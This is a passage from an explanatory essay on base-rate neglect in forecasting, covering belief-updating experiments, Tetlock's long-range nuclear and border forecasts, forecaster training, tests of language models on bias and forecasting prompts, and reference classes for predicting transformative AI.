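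Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their position and that people's judgments of frequency also show large, systematic biases. They had already acknowledged in 1983 that changing the wording could reduce a related error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. The dispute was therefore more about what the improvement proves than about whether counts help. The frequentist defence creates a serious problem for forecasting, because it treats the kind of question forecasters have to answer as meaningless. Von Mises's example of such a question was whether Germany would at some time be at war with Liberia.

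Later results were more modest than the 1995 figure. According to Simply Psychology's *Base Rate Fallacy*, a 2017 meta-analysis found that natural frequencies help but that most people still fail. Likewise, counts and a diagram helped in the experiment by Enke and colleagues in Nairobi, but most students still answered wrongly.

### Partial weight on the prior and on the evidence

The formula of Benjamin and colleagues gives the prior too little weight but treats the evidence correctly. In practice, people can misjudge both. A more general model therefore has two exponents:

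**posterior odds = (prior odds)ᵃ × (likelihood ratio)ᵇ**

The exponent *a* is the α in the earlier formula. A person under-reacts to the evidence if *b* is below 1 and over-reacts if it is above 1.

For the medical test with a prior of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 4, setting *a* to 0.5 and *b* to 1 gives a posterior probability of 29% instead of 4%. The prior odds are 1 to 99, and raising them to the power 0.5 gives 0.1005. Multiplying by 4 gives posterior odds of 0.402, which is a probability of 0.402 ÷ 1.402, or 29%. Odds of 0.1005 correspond to a probability of about 9%, so giving the prior half its proper weight has the same effect here as believing that the base rate is 9% when it is 1%.

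The table shows what the model gives for the same 1% prior with weak evidence and with strong evidence.

| Weight on prior (*a*) | Weight on evidence (*b*) | Likelihood ratio 4 | Likelihood ratio 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.9% (correct) | 80% (correct) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 29% | 98% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 17% | 67% |

The person in the bottom row gives half weight to both the base rate and the evidence. When the evidence is weak, her estimate is more than four times too high, so she appears to neglect the base rate. She reasons the same way when the evidence is strong, but her estimate is then too low, so she appears to rely on the base rate too much. A single estimate that is too close to the base rate therefore doesn't show that someone overvalues base rates, because they may undervalue the evidence.

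To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary both the prior and the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the model into a sum:

**log posterior odds = *a* × log prior odds + *b* × log likelihood ratio**

Researchers can then estimate *a* and *b* by regression, a method that goes back to the economist David Grether in 1980. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler used it in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2025), in an experiment with priors of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, and found modest base-rate neglect. When the prior is 1/2, the log of the prior odds is zero, so *a* has no effect and researchers can study *b* on its own.

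An estimate of *a* for a group may not describe anyone in it. If some people use only the base rate and others use only the evidence, the average will look as if everyone gave the base rate partial weight. The answers to the motor problem suggest this kind of mixture, because they included both extremes and values in between.

### When beliefs move too little

Before Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, psychologists mostly worried about the opposite error. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards and others asked people which of two populations a sample had come from. In a well-known example, one bag contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another contains 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 8 red chips and 4 blue ones, replacing each chip before the next draw. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the posterior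 odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. People typically say 70% to 80%. Edwards called this underreaction to the evidence conservatism. In the model, it corresponds to a *b* of about 0.25 to 0.4.

Bar-Hillel thought that conservatism was a product of the task. She wrote that a researcher could produce "conservatism or radicalism at will" by choosing how informative the evidence was compared with the base rate. This turned out to be nearly right, although the strength of the evidence matters even when the base rate plays no part.

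Augenblick and colleagues noticed that earlier experiments had rarely used weak evidence. They told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards with equal probability, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. Participants saw one card and said how likely each deck was. The researchers varied the mix of suits so that, after one card, the correct probability for the more likely deck ranged from barely above 50% to about 95%.

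Participants treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from over-reacting to under-reacting at the point where a card should have moved them to 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If *S* is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the strength that people perceived on average was roughly

**0.88 × *S*⁰·⁷⁶**

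Under this formula, evidence that should move someone from 50% to 95% moves her only to about 88%, and evidence that should move her from 50% to 50.5% moves her to 51.1%. The second error is tiny, but such errors can accumulate. If she used the formula to update on 50 of these weak pieces of evidence, one at a time and all pointing the same way, she would reach 90% when the correct figure was 73%.

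Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people usually know which way a piece of news should shift their beliefs, but not how far. They make a rough estimate of the news's strength and adjust it towards a middling value because they know it is rough. As a result, they overestimate the strength of weak news and underestimate the strength of strong news. If people aren't sure which way the news should shift their beliefs, the theory predicts that they will usually under-react.

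The pattern also appeared in a more familiar setting, when Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning before and after a scoring play. A first-quarter basket is weak evidence of who will win, but a fourth-quarter basket can be strong evidence. The fans over-reacted early in the game and under-reacted late in it.

Real-money markets are harder to test because nobody knows the right probability at each moment. The researchers used the fact that a Bayesian's forecasts should move, on average, only as much as they reduce uncertainty. They measured movement as the sum of squared changes in the forecast probability *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*). A forecast that goes from 50% to 70% and back has a movement of 0.08 but does not reduce uncertainty. This can happen once by bad luck, but if it happens regularly, the forecaster is over-reacting.

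They applied the test to betting on about 260,000 sporting events and to about 20 years of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In both markets, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off. In the last two weeks before an option expired, prices moved too little or about the right amount. This evidence is less direct than the evidence from the experiments, because prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, and time to the outcome is only a stand-in for how informative the news is.

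The effect of distance also appears in surveys. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note that over-reaction is more common in people's forecasts of economic and financial variables, particularly at long horizons, while under-reaction is more common in laboratory inference problems. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, show that someone who pays too little attention to several features of a problem at once can over-react to both weak and strong evidence.

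People also tend to underweight the number of pieces of evidence. In an earlier version of their paper, Augenblick and colleagues report that participants who received several signals under-reacted to how many there were. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein argue that people fail to see that two weak positive signals of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. Suppose the prior is 1% and each signal has a likelihood ratio of 10. One signal raises the probability to 9%, and a second, independent one raises it to 50%. Someone who averages the two signals, as participants did with the two witnesses, would stay near 9%.

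### Rare events learned from experience

A person can also start with too low a base rate. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who learn about a gamble by sampling its outcomes tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are, while people who read the probabilities tend to give those outcomes too much weight.

Part of the reason is that small samples often miss rare events. If an outcome has a 10% chance and a person samples ten times, there is a 35% chance that she never sees it and only a 26% chance that she sees it more than once. So more people will underestimate it than overestimate it, even if everyone remembers their sample perfectly. The effect is stronger for rarer events. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, someone who has worked in the field for 20 years has an 82% chance of never having seen one. If she relies on her own experience,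 she may take the base rate to be zero.

### Which error to expect

These findings give a forecaster some idea of which way her estimate is likely to be wrong:

- If the base rate is a bare statistic and the evidence is a specific or causal fact about the case, she will probably give the base rate too little weight.
- If the base rate comes with a causal story, she is more likely to use it. The danger then is that she picks a statistic because it makes a good story, as people did with the dreaming couples.
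- If the figures are percentages, she is more likely to leave the base rate out than if they are counts from one population.
- If she follows a stream of minor news about a distant outcome, she will probably move too much on each item.
- If she receives one very informative piece of evidence, or several independent pieces that agree, she will probably stay too close to her prior.
- If she knows of a rare event only from her own experience, her base rate is probably too low.
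- If she starts from another forecaster's estimate that already takes the base rate into account, adjusting for the base rate again will count it twice.

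## How the error distorts forecasts of rare events, and what reduces it

In the medical-test and taxicab problems, the experimenter states the base rate, but a forecaster usually has to find it herself, and nothing in the question prompts her to look. In 2019, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, asked forecasters whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium or longer range between 20 June and 30 September. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues compare two of the answers in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

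The second forecaster had only part of a base rate, and still had to decide how many years to count and convert a yearly chance into a chance for a window of about 100 days. A yearly chance of 30%, for example, would become about 10% for that window. The first forecaster could skip these steps without noticing, because a story about Kim's character already suggests an answer.

Nobody knows the correct probability for a question like this, so researchers can't mark a single forecast right or wrong as they can with the taxicab problem. They have to compare many forecasts with what happened, which can take decades for rare events.

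### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

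There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group described themselves as specialists in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group were specialists in border disputes and secession. The others were well-educated generalists.

Even when the outcomes are known, the base rate depends on which countries are listed. Tetlock and colleagues used 21 nuclear suspects for each year, including countries with weapons programmes and countries that had given them up. India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out tests. Because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, 5 of the 42 questions had a positive outcome within 25 years, a base rate of 12%. The rate would have been far lower if the lists had covered every country in the world. For borders, 9 of 40 questions ended in a change, or 23%.

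The researchers compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that always gives the base rate. The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used the frequencies observed by 2022. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

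| Outcome and horizon | Base rate | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
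| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists clearly beat the generalists, and over 10 and 25 years they also beat both rules by a wide margin. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. The generalists' averages were 52% and 13%. On borders, the specialists did no better than the generalists, though both groups beat the base rate.

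The forecasters therefore gained a lot from knowing about the individual cases, though some of what looks like inside knowledge may be a better choice of reference class. The base-rate rule was crude, since it gave Sweden the same probability as Pakistan. A narrower reference class, such as countries with an active weapons programme, would have distinguished the two without any special insight into either. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that a few questions, such as whether a country has an active programme and whether it sees a threat to its existence, would be enough to reproduce the specialists' forecasts.

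The study is small, and its designers chose slow-moving topics to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country. But the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons still seems fairly robust. It remained when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired the bomb, and again as if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed.

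### Predicting too much change

If people judge probability by resemblance, they should predict dramatic events too often when the events fit the story. The nuclear forecasts partly support this. Over 25 years, the average forecast was about 6 percentage points too high, against a base rate of 12%. Generalists were wrong in 37 of the 83 cases where they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, and specialists were wrong in 15 of 66. Tetlock and colleagues had instead expected specialists to raise more false alarms than generalists, because people who study a danger have a professional interest in its seeming large.

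The border forecasts were slightly too low, by an average of 2 points across the three horizons. People predicted too little change in this case, so forecasters don't always over-predict.

Neither result is strong evidence about human judgment in general, because both come from one period and the events in it were connected. Of the nine border changes, three involved Ethiopia, two Russia and two Serbia. If one or two regional conflicts had gone differently, the border forecasts might have looked too high instead.

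### Probabilities that hardly grow with time

Forecasters who leave out the base rate may also overlook how long a period the question covers. A base rate is a frequency over a stated period, such as launches per year or new nuclear powers in 25 years, but an impression of a country isn't tied to any period. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people often think in terms of propensities, such as a regime being "aggressive", and that these labels last. Someone who turns "aggressive" into a probability may give much the same number for the next 5 years as for the next 25.

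The forecasters in this study took some account of time. Their average probability rose by 4 points between the 5-year and 10-year forecasts and by another 8 points between the 10-year and 25-year forecasts. To test whether this was enough, the researchers calculated what each person's 5-year forecast implied for longer periods if the hazard stayed constant. A 20% chance over 5 years, for example, becomes 36% over 10 and 67% over 25. Most people whose 5-year forecast was 10% or more gave lower forecasts for the longer periods than this calculation implies. Specialists in nuclear weapons came closest to the implied values.

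The gap may exist because people stayed too close to their first number, or because they believed the risk would fall. Tetlock and colleagues accept that risks change over time but doubt that such changes explain the gap in the period they studied.

In 1997 the forecasters also gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table compares their average answers with the probabilities their 10-year average implies if the yearly risk stays constant.

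| Period | Generalists | Implied by their 10-year figure | Nuclear specialists | Implied by their 10-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13% | | 5% | |
| 25 years | 18% | 29% | 11% | 12% |
| 50 years | 30% | 50% | 29% | 23% |
| 100 years | 42% | 75% | 40% | 40% |

The specialists' averages imply a nearly constant yearly risk. The generalists' figures imply a yearly risk of 1.4% in the first decade and an average of about 0.45% after that. If the generalists had no reason to expect such a fall, their short-range figure was too high or their long-range figure was too low.

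One weakness of this comparison is that averages can flatten even when every individual is consistent. Suppose half the group thinks nuclear war is impossible and the other half gives it 26% per decade, each consistently. Their average is 13% for a decade but only 48% for a century. The generalists did disagree widely, so we can't tell from the table how many of them were inconsistent. The comparison with each person's own 5-year forecast is better evidence. For the same reason, if a single forecaster is unsure how high the hazard is, her probabilities should rise more slowly than a constant hazard implies.

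A forecaster can still use this calculation to check her own work by converting her forecasts for different dates into annual hazards and asking whether she believes the pattern. If the hazard falls by two-thirds after ten years, she should be able to explain why.

### Adding up vivid scenarios

A forecaster can also inflate a probability by dividing the event into parts and judging each one separately. In a study published in 1994, Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler asked Stanford students what share of deaths came from unnatural causes. The average answer was 32% when students judged the category as a whole, but the answers added up to 53% when they judged accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately. The true figure was about 8%.

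Both answers were far too high, but splitting the category made the total worse. Each part brings its own examples to mind, and people judge it on those examples without checking how much is left for everything else. The same can happen when a forecaster imagines three ways a government might fall, finds each fairly plausible and gives each 15%. Her total is then 45%, though she might have said 20% if she had considered the event as a whole. If governments of that kind fall in 5% of years, that figure covers all the routes together, so she had no occasion to use it when judging each route separately.

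Adding detail to a scenario can lead people to commit the conjunction fallacy, because an extra condition can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. This is one reason to be cautious about detailed scenarios of the future of AI.

Splitting a question into parts can help if the forecaster follows the rules of probability. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will be a nuclear power in ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other gives it a 90% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 20% chance of getting the bomb. Breaking the forecast into steps shows that they disagree widely about both, even though their totals match. When the parts are alternative routes to the same outcome, it is sensible to estimate the whole from its base rate first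 and then make the parts fit within that estimate.

### Rounding a small chance to zero

A forecaster who is wary of dramatic stories may overcorrect and conclude that nothing will happen. Tetlock's forecasters had to use a scale with steps of 10 percentage points. When some complained that it was too coarse for unlikely events, he told them to round to zero if a probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. Of their judgments, 65% were zero.

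On such a scale, a country with a 4% chance of building a bomb gets the same forecast as one with a one-in-a-million chance. A forecaster who believes the chance is 4% but writes down zero worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0016. But the rounding matters, because a zero stays at zero whatever evidence arrives and however many years the forecast covers. Someone who rounds a 1% annual risk down to zero will see no risk even over a century.

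Always predicting that nothing will happen is hard to beat if forecasters are judged by how often they are right. Over all three horizons, this rule was right on about 92% of the nuclear questions, while the specialists' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 96% of cases (excluding forecasts of exactly 50%). On borders, the rule was right about 85% of the time, compared with 90% for specialists. But it missed every nuclear test and every border change, including Russia's with Ukraine. Because the rule always gives the same answer, it can't help anyone decide whether to prepare for such an event.

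The forecasts of nuclear war show how much a good record can depend on the event not happening. The specialists gave lower probabilities than the generalists for the first 10 and 25 years. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists scored better, at 0.01 compared with 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated the scores for an imaginary history in which nuclear war broke out between 1997 and 2007, and the specialists did worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73.

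The actual history can't show which group had the better estimate, because even a risk as high as 5% a year would have left a 28% chance of 25 years without a war. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes with a rule that penalises people more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

### An hour of training

The best evidence on how to improve such forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in IARPA's forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. The project recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast political and economic events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. It randomly assigned some volunteers to a short training course and others to no training.

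The course took less than an hour. It taught people to look for comparison classes and base rates, adjust forecasts according to the strength of new evidence, average independent estimates, use statistical models with care, and watch for common biases. Among volunteers who worked alone, those who took the course had better Brier scores than the others in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%.

These are good results for so little teaching, but teaching people about base rates can't alone explain them. In the first year, the project gave a third group a different course, on thinking in scenarios, which taught people to make their probabilities add up, challenge their assumptions, identify the main causes and consider the best and worst cases. This group improved by 11%, about as much as the group that learned about comparison classes. Perhaps the two courses corrected different mistakes,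 or perhaps any sensible instruction makes people more careful.

In the fourth year, the project asked trained forecasters to tick which of its principles they had used in each explanation. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when forecasters ticked comparison classes. This suggests that comparison classes help, but it doesn't show that they caused the better accuracy. For example, people who ticked reviewing past mistakes had worse scores, presumably because they reviewed them after a forecast had gone wrong.

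Practice helped as well. Trained and untrained volunteers both became more accurate over a year, and in three of the four years those who made more forecasts per question tended to be more accurate. Having taken part in an earlier year made no significant difference by itself. The tournament's questions mostly closed within a year, and many were not about rare events, so it is unclear how much the training would help with an event that has a one in a thousand chance.

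### What accurate forecasters write

A ticked box doesn't reliably show how someone reasoned, so Karvetski and colleagues analyzed forecasters' written explanations. They trained a program to estimate the probability that an explanation used a comparison class, based on words such as "average", "last", "year" and "between". They then averaged these estimates for each forecaster and compared the averages with the forecasters' accuracy.

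In a 2019 tournament with 485 forecasters hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the correlation between the program's estimate and accuracy was 0.18. In the Good Judgment Project's data it was 0.32, the highest for any measured feature of the writing, which accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy. In the fourth year, the program's estimate had a correlation with accuracy of 0.33, compared with only 0.15 for the forecasters' own ticks.

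Accurate forecasters also wrote more, focused more on the past and less on the future, and more often weighed opposing considerations. Longer explanations were much more likely to mention a comparison class, although mentioning one predicted accuracy better than length did. Forecasters who work hard on a question may look up its history, read the news and consider objections, and any of these could explain their accuracy.

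The project also told some forecasters that it would judge their explanations by how well they followed the training guidelines. These forecasters used comparison classes slightly more, by about the same amount as people who had received the training, but their accuracy improved less than half as much. This suggests that people can learn to mention a comparison class without getting much benefit from it. To benefit, they also have to pick a relevant one and use it to adjust their forecast.

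The superforecasters, whom the project selected for their top accuracy in earlier years, used comparison classes more than other people. They also worked in teams, and teamwork by itself improved accuracy about twice as much as training. Their results therefore reflect talent, training and discussion, which makes the role of base rates hard to isolate.

Averaging people's forecasts also helps, because some of their errors cancel out. In the study of nuclear weapons and borders, the average of enough forecasts beat both the typical individual and the base rate, and the benefit was largest at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues also tested a method that takes the base rate as its prior and uses each person's departure from it to estimate how much information the group has. This did better than a simple average at 5 and 10 years but slightly worse at 25, probably because people have different useful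 information about the near future, while their disagreements about the distant future are mostly noise. However, the method used the base rates observed by 2022, so the gain should be smaller for a forecaster who has to guess them in advance.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick up people's mistakes. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2025), Bini, Cong and colleagues put classic psychology questions to 12 models, 100 times each. Ten of the questions concerned beliefs, and one of those tested base-rate neglect. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus each did so on eight, and Meta's Llama 3 70B on five. Smaller and older models did worse, with Gemini 1.0 Pro, for example, giving mostly rational answers to two.

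On this evidence, the larger models of 2023 and 2024 were better than most people at textbook problems, but they may have seen these famous questions and their solutions during training. The base-rate question also includes the base rate, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model would look for one when nobody mentions it. Bini and colleagues found that telling a model to act as a rational investor made its answers somewhat more rational. Adding more useful information to that instruction did not reduce the biases.

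A second test was less encouraging. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models a set of problems that mixed base-rate neglect with other errors of judgment, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. All three showed some bias, and instructions meant to reduce it slightly lowered accuracy on the set. Because the results don't separate the errors, they can't show whether base-rate neglect got better or worse.

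Huang and colleagues reduced the measured bias by 26% to 32% across all their problem types by directly altering the models' internal activity. For errors of judgment, they built this intervention from prompts whose "unbiased" version included the statement that similar past cases do not reliably predict the future. That may be good advice against some biases, but it is close to telling a forecaster to ignore the reference class. Such an intervention could make base-rate neglect worse while improving the overall score.

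Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of a base-rate instruction in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave four models 100 questions about events in late 2024, after the models' training data ended. They used a control prompt that requested only a probability and 37 others that each added an instruction. One instruction was to consider first how often similar events had happened, then look at the details and adjust from that starting point. Another was to say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur, which is a natural-frequency version of the same idea.

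| Instruction | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change in Brier score, simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Count out of 100 similar cases | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 |

A negative number is an improvement. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so starting from the base rate made them about 5% better in the main analysis. This improvement could easily have been chance, given how many prompts the researchers tried. The first two instructions had a statistically significant benefit only in the simpler analysis, which ignores differences in difficulty between questions. The harm from the Bayesian instruction was statistically significant in both analyses.

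Asking the models to use Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts worse, even though Bayes' rule is the correct method. A possible explanation is that they used made-up likelihood ratios that overstated the evidence. With this instruction, their forecasts were an average of 20 points away from 50%, compared with 13 points for the control, although they had no new information.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising instructions and added two OpenAI models, o1 and o1-mini, that work through a problem before answering. No combination reliably improved accuracy. Combining the base-rate instruction with step-by-step reasoning gave the same accuracy as the control prompt.

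One prompt, written by experienced human forecasters, made accuracy significantly worse in the main analysis. The model had to think of two or three statements that would change the odds if true, give new odds for each, and then settle on a final figure. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%, compared with 42% to 45% across all prompts for the models whose averages the researchers report. Perhaps imagining ways for an event to happen made it seem more likely, as it does with people, but the study was not designed to test this.

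These experiments used models released by the end of 2024, which much more capable systems have since replaced. The questions are also a poor test of forecasting rare events. Many were about whether a price or temperature would be higher a week later, where the base rate is close to 50% and ignoring it barely reduces accuracy. A better test would use questions with base rates of 1% or less, and enough of them for some of the events to occur.

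## Choosing a reference class for transformative AI

A forecaster who wants to start from a base rate must first decide which cases to count. A proposed railway tunnel, for example, is both a rail project and a tunnel. In data that Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl published in 2002, rail projects cost an average of 45% more than their planners had estimated, and bridges and tunnels cost 34% more. The railway tunnel also belongs with other projects in its country and other projects by its contractor, and each of these groups has its own average.

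Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and probability theory doesn't solve it. Suppose 40 of 100 rail projects and 30 of 100 bridges and tunnels went badly over budget. If five railway tunnels were counted in both groups, the totals would be the same whether all five went badly over budget or none did, so we can't calculate the rate for railway tunnels from them.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But every project has details that no other project shares, so a forecaster who keeps narrowing the class will end up with only her own project in it and no past outcomes to count. She still has to decide when to stop narrowing, and whether to narrow by country or by contractor.

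Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects every account of probability that gives real guidance, including accounts on which a probability is a degree of belief. People usually treat it as a difficulty for frequentists such as von Mises. Hájek thought the question of what the tunnel's probability of an overrun really is dissolves, because there is only a probability *given* that it is a rail project, another *given* that it is a tunnel, and so on. He conceded that we still have to ask which of these probabilities a person should act on.

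*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. The arrival of transformative AI is an individual case.

### Large projects, where past cases are plentiful

Reference classes work best where there are many finished cases and the outcome is easy to measure, as with the cost of large construction projects. Kahneman and Lovallo observed in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Kahneman's explanation in *McKinsey Quarterly* is that a plan can fail in many ways, most of them too unlikely for the planners to anticipate, although something will probably go wrong. If 50 independent mishaps each have a 2% chance of happening, the chance of at least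 one is 64%. The record of earlier projects includes the effects of such mishaps even if nobody can list them.

The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. Planners collect finished projects of the same kind, record how far each one's cost exceeded its estimate, and raise the new estimate according to how much risk the funder will accept. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the procedure's first practical use, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. For rail projects, his data imply that planners must add 40% to the estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% to cut the risk of an overrun to 10%.

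In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found the evidence generally favourable but mixed. The method gave better forecasts than conventional ones for public buildings in Turkey and transport projects in Britain. But one researcher who followed a large Danish public project for years found no improvement, and Iceland's road administration had little need for the method because its estimates were already good. Among 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, reference class forecasting would have prevented some bad dams but also blocked some good ones.

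Much of the research concerns how broad the class should be. Servranckx and colleagues studied 52 projects and found that matching them on more properties made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects remained in the class. Batselier and Vanhoucke compared four classes, ranging from all construction projects to office finishing, and found that reference class forecasting outperformed other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Other researchers keep a broad class but give more weight to the projects most like the new one.

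Even this field has cases with no precedent. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan recommend comparing one with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. This is sensible, but forecasters then have to judge which projects are similarly novel, and they can't check that judgment against data until a plant exists.

A forecaster of transformative AI is in the same position and can work in four steps:

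1. List several classes before finding out what any of them implies, so that the answer doesn't influence the choice.
2. In each class, count how often the outcome occurred and out of how many cases or years.
3. Judge whether the process that produced those outcomes resembles the one that would produce transformative AI.
4. Report the range of base rates as well as any average, because an average depends on how many classes of each kind happened to be on the list.

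Participants in the AI debate mostly argue from past predictions of AI, accelerations of economic growth and the spread of earlier technologies. (Another class, the record of ambitious research goals, matters mainly as an input to a prior.)

### Past predictions of AI

In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be able to take on science's most difficult problems by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Many people have concluded from cases like this that because people have repeatedly over-hyped AI, today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, had encountered this view.

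In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI instead of relying on anecdotes. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered the predictions from the literature since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to one date, using the midpoint if the person had given a range. Thirty-four predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Fifteen had already failed, and these had looked about as far ahead as the rest. The data didn't support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

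Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this finding came from misreading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had taken one column to mean "this person is an expert", but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong then supplied a new breakdown by occupation, in which "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on general AI.

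| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although the data are sparse. AGI researchers may know more about the subject than others, or they may have chosen the field because they were already optimistic about it. The data in the table are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

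AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the data, contains 65 predictions. Those made before 2000 and those made after put AI about equally far in the future, which fits the joke that AI is always twenty years away. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they are a poor test of whether the horizon stays fixed over longer periods. The six made before 1980 were more optimistic than the rest.

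These data are good evidence that people have been bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, but much weaker evidence that it is far away. Until it arrives, every prediction whose date has passed must have failed. This is true whether it arrives next year or in 2300, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is 1. The failures provide no evidence about timing beyond the fact that human-level AI hasn't arrived yet. But they do affect how much a forecaster should trust the next confident prediction. If people announce that AI is twenty years off whatever the state of the technology, such an announcement shouldn't move her far from her prior in either direction.

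Armstrong and Sotala similarly argued that the record justified much greater uncertainty about any AI timeline. They did not argue for a later date. A forecaster who widens her distribution moves some probability to later dates and some to earlier ones. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) extended the analysis to five well-known cases, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of 1960s AI, which Muehlhauser found impressive in hindsight.

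The count is also one-sided, because a prediction that is too early fails on its date, but nobody can show that a prediction is too late until AI arrives. In 2012 only 15 of the 95 predictions had failed, mainly because most of the others hadn't come due. The median predicted date in AI Impacts' version is in the 2030s.

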